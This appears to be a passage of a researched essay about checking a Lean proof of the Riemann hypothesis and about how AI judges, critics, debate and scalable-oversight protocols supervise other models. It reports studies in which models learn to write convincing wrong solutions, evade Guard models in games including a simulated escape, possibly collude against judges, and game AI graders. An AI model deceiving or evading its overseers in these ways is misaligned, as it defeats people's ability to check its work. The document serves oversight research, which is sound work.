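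Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The differences between the written proof and the code matter to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean may never have checked the lemma as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating ambiguous mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than solving the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that always works, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

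Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because there was no written version to compare.

### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it runs the search procedures the file calls for, turns the results into proof terms and passes them to the kernel. Compiling a large project requires a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until he could see it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

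The code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis compiled on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules, one for each file, compiled without errors, finishing at 16:43 UTC. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies. They were identical byte for byte, so nobody had substituted an altered version of Mathlib. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

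Compiling unfamiliar Lean code is risky because the code can run programs on the user's computer. Buzzard kept Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files. A malicious program could also interfere with Lean as it runs and make a false theorem appear to pass. Volunteers therefore recompiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a sandbox without network access, and Maier reports that this produced exactly the same export.

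### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean theorem called riemannHypothesis might not state the Riemann hypothesis. Lean lets users introduce their own notation, so a line that looks familiar can mean something else. For instance, if a library replaced the zeta function with a function that is never zero, a statement about all its zeros would be trivially true.

To rule this out, the verifiers wrote a separate *challenge file*, which contains the five statements without proofs and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then compared this file with Alpöge's code, each using its own implementation of the comparison. The comparison has to include the definitions behind each statement, and the definitions behind those, because a change to any of them could change the theorem. Con-leche accepted 51,692 *declarations* (definitions and theorems) in the exported challenge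 file. Both tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the statements in the challenge file.

A proof can also cheat by assuming what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets users add axioms, and it treats an unfinished proof as if it rested on one. Sutherland used Lean's command for listing axioms and found that all five theorems depend on only three, which are standard in Lean:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
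- If a type has members, it is possible to choose one.
- If we group items that we consider equivalent, equivalent items end up in the same group.

The log records 15 axioms in everything the code had loaded, and all of them come from Lean itself.

### Is the proof valid?

Lean's kernel had accepted every step, but the kernel might have had a bug, or the code might have interfered with it during compilation. The verifiers therefore exported the definitions and proof terms to a 61.6-gigabyte file (7.7 gigabytes compressed).

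A checker reads the export as data, without running any of the programs in Alpöge's code. Even if one of those programs had tampered with the export, a sound checker would still reject a false theorem.

Another method is to pass the contents of the compiled modules through the kernel again. This also avoids running the original code, but according to Lean's manual, the tool does not check that the files have a valid format. An attacker could exploit this with a deliberately corrupted file.

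Sutherland used both methods. These were the results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, a few hours after the code first compiled:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted |
| nanoda | The export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest development version | The export, with 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
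| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted, but five modules needed a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | The export | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean | None | Could not read files from the older version of Lean that the proof used |
| Official Lean kernel, normal and "paranoid" versions | The export | Still running |

De Moura explains that the paranoid version of the kernel stops if it detects that its memory is corrupted, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

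None of the checkers rejected the proof. The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron declined it because they did not support one kind of definition that it uses, but con-ron had also accepted the proof by 22 November. The five modules that timed out in lean4lean contain long calculations. Raising the time limit did not change the checker's rules, so it did not make a false acceptance any easier.

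The Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by 21 November, but Maier reports that its runs were still unfinished the following morning. The two accounts may refer to different runs. Either way, the official kernel had accepted all the compiled modules. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtained the same result in a separate check at the University of Waterloo.

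The proof could be invalid only if it exploited a bug in every one of these checkers. In July, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had exploited bugs in two of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also passed con-leche, which has a soundness theorem, so an invalid proof would also have to get around that theorem, for example through a bug in the compiler that con-leche depends on.

Claude is a possible common source of error, because it helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. But the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's word. People wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and anyone can repeat the checks from the published files. Running con-leche takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

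A long proof without Lean code is much harder to check. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. But Persiflage (2026) warns in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a mathematician's blog, that AI models often raise serious objections to errors that are easy to fix, so someone still has to work out whether these problems are serious.

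### What the 76,000-line version changes

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. They also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about five 40-hour weeks to read the short version and about 19 to read the longer one.

The length of an AI-written proof may tell us little about how long it needs to be. Alpöge said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and said the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also thought that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

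The short version was also easier to check. Rubinstein compiled all 794 of its modules and ran comparator in its paranoid mode. In about five hours, the tool confirmed the five statements, and six kernels accepted the proof: the official kernel's normal and paranoid versions, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Because a theorem needs only one valid proof, anyone waiting for the slow runs on the original could rely on these instead.

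However, the two versions use different releases of Mathlib, so their five statements could differ in meaning even though the text is identical. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland compared the definitions and found that the top-level ones matched but some lower-level ones differed, and had not formally checked that they were equivalent. A real difference in meaning is unlikely because these definitions are so well studied. It would be a more serious concern for a theorem that relied on thousands of lines of new definitions.

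People could now read the whole proof in weeks instead of decades, but the kernels find errors far more reliably than readers do. The shorter reading time mainly helps mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true.

### Certified but not understood

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results, all announced on 20 November, by how "digested" they were. All three involved heavy use of AI and came with Lean code. One result about the equations of fluid flow had a proof that people could read. Another had a paper that set out a clear strategy but still needed proper writing up. The Riemann hypothesis result came last because it had only Lean code. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody could then explain it from beginning to end.

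Mathematicians did begin to map it within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into fourteen components, which fit into three main steps:

1. Show that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout a range from Y to Y^1.5, and that such ranges exist however large Y has to be.
2. Show that a zero with real part greater than ½ would break this limit, so there is no such zero.
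3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from the zeros at negative even numbers, each zero s has a partner at 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right, where there are none, so all of them must lie on the line.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses ideas from many parts of modern number theory. The people who made the map isolated the rest of the argument and had two kernels check that the limit on the sum does imply the Riemann hypothesis. Readers can therefore study that part with confidence before they understand where the limit comes from.

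Rubinstein has gone further with a 265-page guide for the zeta function alone, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide aims to put the argument into the language of classical number theory. The 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code has no such gaps, but a mathematician cannot yet use the guide to follow the argument from known results.

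Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage replied that this view dates from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it, and that Alpöge should hardly have thrown the proof away instead. Alpöge had not claimed the usual intellectual credit, and now everyone could try to understand the proof. One reader commented that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either.

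Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, makes a stronger case for Conrad's side, although she is criticizing OpenAI's October release. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it, including which ideas are new and which are well known. She says that OpenAI's papers fail to credit ideas properly, contain serious errors and are extremely hard to follow, and that OpenAI left out code it had promised for some of them. She also argues that publishing them discouraged mathematicians who were already writing up similar results properly.

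The objection seems to me much stronger against unreliable papers than against Alpöge's code. Experts can spend months checking a paper that has no formal proof before they know whether it is right, whereas the Lean code took a few hours to check and was not presented as an explanation. But Huiberts is right that someone still has to explain the proof, and somebody other than the author may do much of that work.

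It also has practical value. The certification covers the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians expect similar hypotheses to hold for much broader families. Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of these. The kernels can check such an extension once somebody has written it, but their acceptance of the present proof does not show which of its 819,000 theorems and lemmas would still work.

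## Can AI systems check what people cannot?

No kernel can judge whether a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis explains it well, or whether the proof's method is worth extending. Most essays, research reports and plans, and much code, also have no formal statement to prove, and there is often too much for people to read. Developers therefore ask other AI models to judge it. These models make mistakes too, so they also need checking, and no kernel short enough for people to read can end this regress. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for recognising reliable supervisors, but people can still collect evidence about whether a particular one is reliable.

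### Checking an AI judge against human labels

An *AI judge* is a model that reads an output and returns a verdict or a score. To validate one, developers usually ask people to label a sample of outputs as right or wrong and then count the judge's mistakes. They can use the error rates to correct the judge's totals. If the judge accepts a share s of all outputs, including a share a of the wrong ones, and rejects a share r of the right ones, then the true share of right outputs is

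(s − a) / (1 − a − r).

Suppose a judge accepts 60 outputs out of 100, and the sample shows that it accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. Then about 50 of the 100 are right. The correction cannot identify the 15 wrong outputs among the 60 that the judge accepted.

There is also a limit to how much human work AI judges can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

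The bigger problem is that the labels have to be right. If people mislabel a fifth of the outputs, a perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time, but a judge that made exactly the same mistakes would agree 100% of the time and so score higher. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable when models begin to surpass the people supervising them. Developers could validate a judge on easier tasks, but its error rate may be higher on hard ones.

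Researchers can study this problem in advance by choosing questions that experts can answer but the judge cannot. They then test whether a method helps the judge reach the experts' answers. Most of the experiments on critics and debate work roughly like this.

### Critics that point out errors

A *critic* is a model that lists possible errors in an output for a person to confirm or dismiss. Recognising an error is often much easier than finding it. If a critic lists a crash when a list is empty, a programmer can run the program with an empty list. A crash proves that the program is wrong, but the program may still have errors if the critic finds none.

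In an early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws in a model's answers when they could see critiques written by a model. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but people also found a greater number of serious ones. They took slightly longer with the critiques because they had more flaws to write up.

OpenAI then trained a critic for code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe. The training had four main steps:

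1. People insert bugs into code that a model wrote, and describe each bug.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. People compare the critiques, looking at whether each one mentions the inserted bug and whether it invents others.
4. The critic learns to write critiques that people would rate highly.

On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the AI critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". But it sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

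In a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. One reason is that people defer to the AI when it is wrong. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were given AI-generated fact-checks of a model's statements. They relied too heavily on fact-checks that included the AI's verdict and explanation, and judged better when to trust the AI if they saw only the evidence it had found. This suggests that an AI critic should direct people to something they can check for themselves.

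### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic has no opponent to point out when it invents an error. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which each of two AI systems criticises the other:

1. Both systems receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks a winner.
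4. Training rewards the winner.

Debate relies on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Suppose a debater claims that White can force a win in a board game within ten moves, and that each player has 30 options at every turn. Checking every line of play would mean examining about 590 trillion lines. In a debate, the opponent names Black's best reply, the first debater answers it, and they continue until the game ends, so the judge has to follow only one line of ten moves. The first debater always has a winning answer if the claim is true, but the opponent can always find a reply that prevents the win if it is false.

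Debate resembles an interactive proof, except that an opponent, rather than a random process, chooses the questions. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more.

Real arguments don't always end in a position the judge can inspect. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but if the argument has 100 plausible steps, challenging one at random has a 1% chance of exposing the mistake.

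The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge that could see only six pixels of an image identified 59% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% when two debaters chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of AI judges from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge's only disadvantage was being less capable. The second situation is closer to supervising a system that knows more than any person.

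### Training solutions to be easy to check

Prover–verifier training makes a model's solutions easier for a weaker checker to judge. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Training repeated three steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using the known answers.
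2. The prover learns two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgments. But they judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the training had also produced a model better at deceiving people.

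Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to check. People with little time made nearly twice as many errors when checking them as when checking solutions from less heavily trained models. But the helpful prover, which was trained to make its solutions easy to check, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The method also needs known answers during training, and it is unclear how well the benefits carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer.

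### Supervising a more capable system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated supervision as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to evade it. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

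1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Researchers used four games to test how well one AI model can check another. In one, a model hid a flaw in a program and another model had to find it. In the debate game, the judge did the checking. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of debate questions, but hardly better on the fourth. More capable debaters gained almost nothing because they were arguing against each other.

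A weak supervisor could also check a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps can lower the chance of success as well as raise it. Suppose a Guard (the supervisor) has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini (the system being checked) when the two are equally capable, and this advantage shrinks by one point for each point by which the Houdini is more capable. The table shows the chance of successfully supervising a system 800 points above the first Guard.

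| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Supervision here works best with four steps, but still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate how often such a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of hidden roles called Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. Debate's higher rate may partly reflect the scoring, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

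These games are simplified. The hidden flaws only had to get past automated tests and the Guard, and many were obvious to people. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Such supervision protocols have also had little use outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, although simpler AI review of code is common.

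### Do AI judges share the same blind spots?

Using a different model as the judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the three wrong answers at random would have given 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

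*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that when nine models graded answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had overrated both and ranked them in the wrong order.

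Panels of judges have the same weakness. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6, because extra checkers cannot remove the misses they all share. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about once in eleven cases.

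Choosing models from different developers reduces the overlap, but not always by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. If each model in a pair accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of the false claims. In one set of tests, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If p is 20%, that would reduce the share of false claims both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering p to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.8%. In the tests themselves, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models' judgments it rose slightly. A more accurate second judge may therefore be worth more than one from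 a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions reveal the errors in those 6 pairs, but the other 4 go undetected because the models also reject the true claim, which makes their answers consistent.

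How much models' errors overlap varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, and describes their errors as independent. But that figure comes from 62 tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.36. Most of the models in these studies were much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the earlier trend has continued, a larger proportion of the remaining ones will be shared.

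### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard for AI to judge because nobody can run one to see whether it is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

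Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The figure rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

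The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time when it used a lot of computation and 48% with less. The other models scored close to 50%, which is chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so general capability was not enough to predict these preferences.

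Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

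The labels record the researchers' judgments, which may be wrong about which research is better. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Still, scores near 50% are more likely to reflect poor judgment than superior judgment, because models changed their answers when the order changed.

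Replacing human opinions with a measurable outcome does not necessarily solve the problem. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

AI does better at research when the results are easier to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, that public tests can detect. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. The agents could check their ideas by training a model and testing it, instead of relying on a judge's opinion, although a test may miss some forms of the behaviour.

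### Reviewing code and proofs

When an AI reviewer reports a bug in a program, it can often supply an input that triggers the bug. A programmer can then confirm the bug by running the program on that input, without trusting the reviewer or knowing how it found the problem. For example, the people who used GPT-5.6 to look for bugs in Lean could demonstrate one with a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

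Unconfirmed reports can burden the people who receive them. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, complained that people were sending him AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. Later that year, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a list of problems found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Rogers's list was more useful partly because the tools were better and partly because he sorted through the results before sending them.

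Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to review because there is usually nothing to run. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues asked models to solve problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad and to grade the solutions. The AI graders gave credit for unjustified reasoning and inflated some scores to as much as 20 times those given by human experts.

By November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a much better reviewer for its model DeepSeekMath-V2. The reviewer read a proof, listed its flaws and gave it a score. At first, training rewarded the reviewer for matching human experts' scores, which it could do while inventing flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the flaws were real. This regress of verifiers ended with people, because experts had labelled examples for the second checker. With the reviewer's help, the model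 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

Competition problems have short solutions that experts can grade, but experts may need days to decide whether an AI reviewer's objection to a 940-page proof like Masullo's is serious. Writing the disputed step in Lean can settle the matter if the formal version matches the original. An AI reviewer that claims a lemma is false can also supply a counterexample for a person or a proof assistant's kernel to check.

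### Which tasks suit AI checking?

AI checking is most reliable when the AI system can produce evidence that would convince someone who does not trust it. The available evidence varies by task.

| Output | Evidence of an error | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | An input that makes it fail | Run the program |
| Informal proof | A counterexample to one of its steps | Work through the counterexample |
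| Factual report | A source that contradicts a claim | Read the source |
| Research proposal | An argument that the plan will not work | Carry out the plan, or ask experts who may disagree |

Such evidence protects people against false alarms but not against errors the reviewer misses. People can estimate how many it misses by planting some errors and counting how many it finds, as Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. Suppose an editor adds 50 errors to a long report, and an AI reviewer finds 40 of them along with 20 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewer has also found about 80% of the genuine errors, and roughly 5 remain. This can work even if the editor could not have found the genuine errors, but those errors may be subtler than the planted ones.

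The estimate also stops being valid if the system that writes the reports learns what the reviewer overlooks. Prover–verifier training produced such a system deliberately, but ordinary training can have a similar effect if an AI judge supplies the rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression. Developers can test for the problem by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a separate judge kept out of training. If only the training judge's scores rise, the model has probably learned to produce what that judge scores highly. If both rise, the work may have improved, or both judges may miss the same faults.
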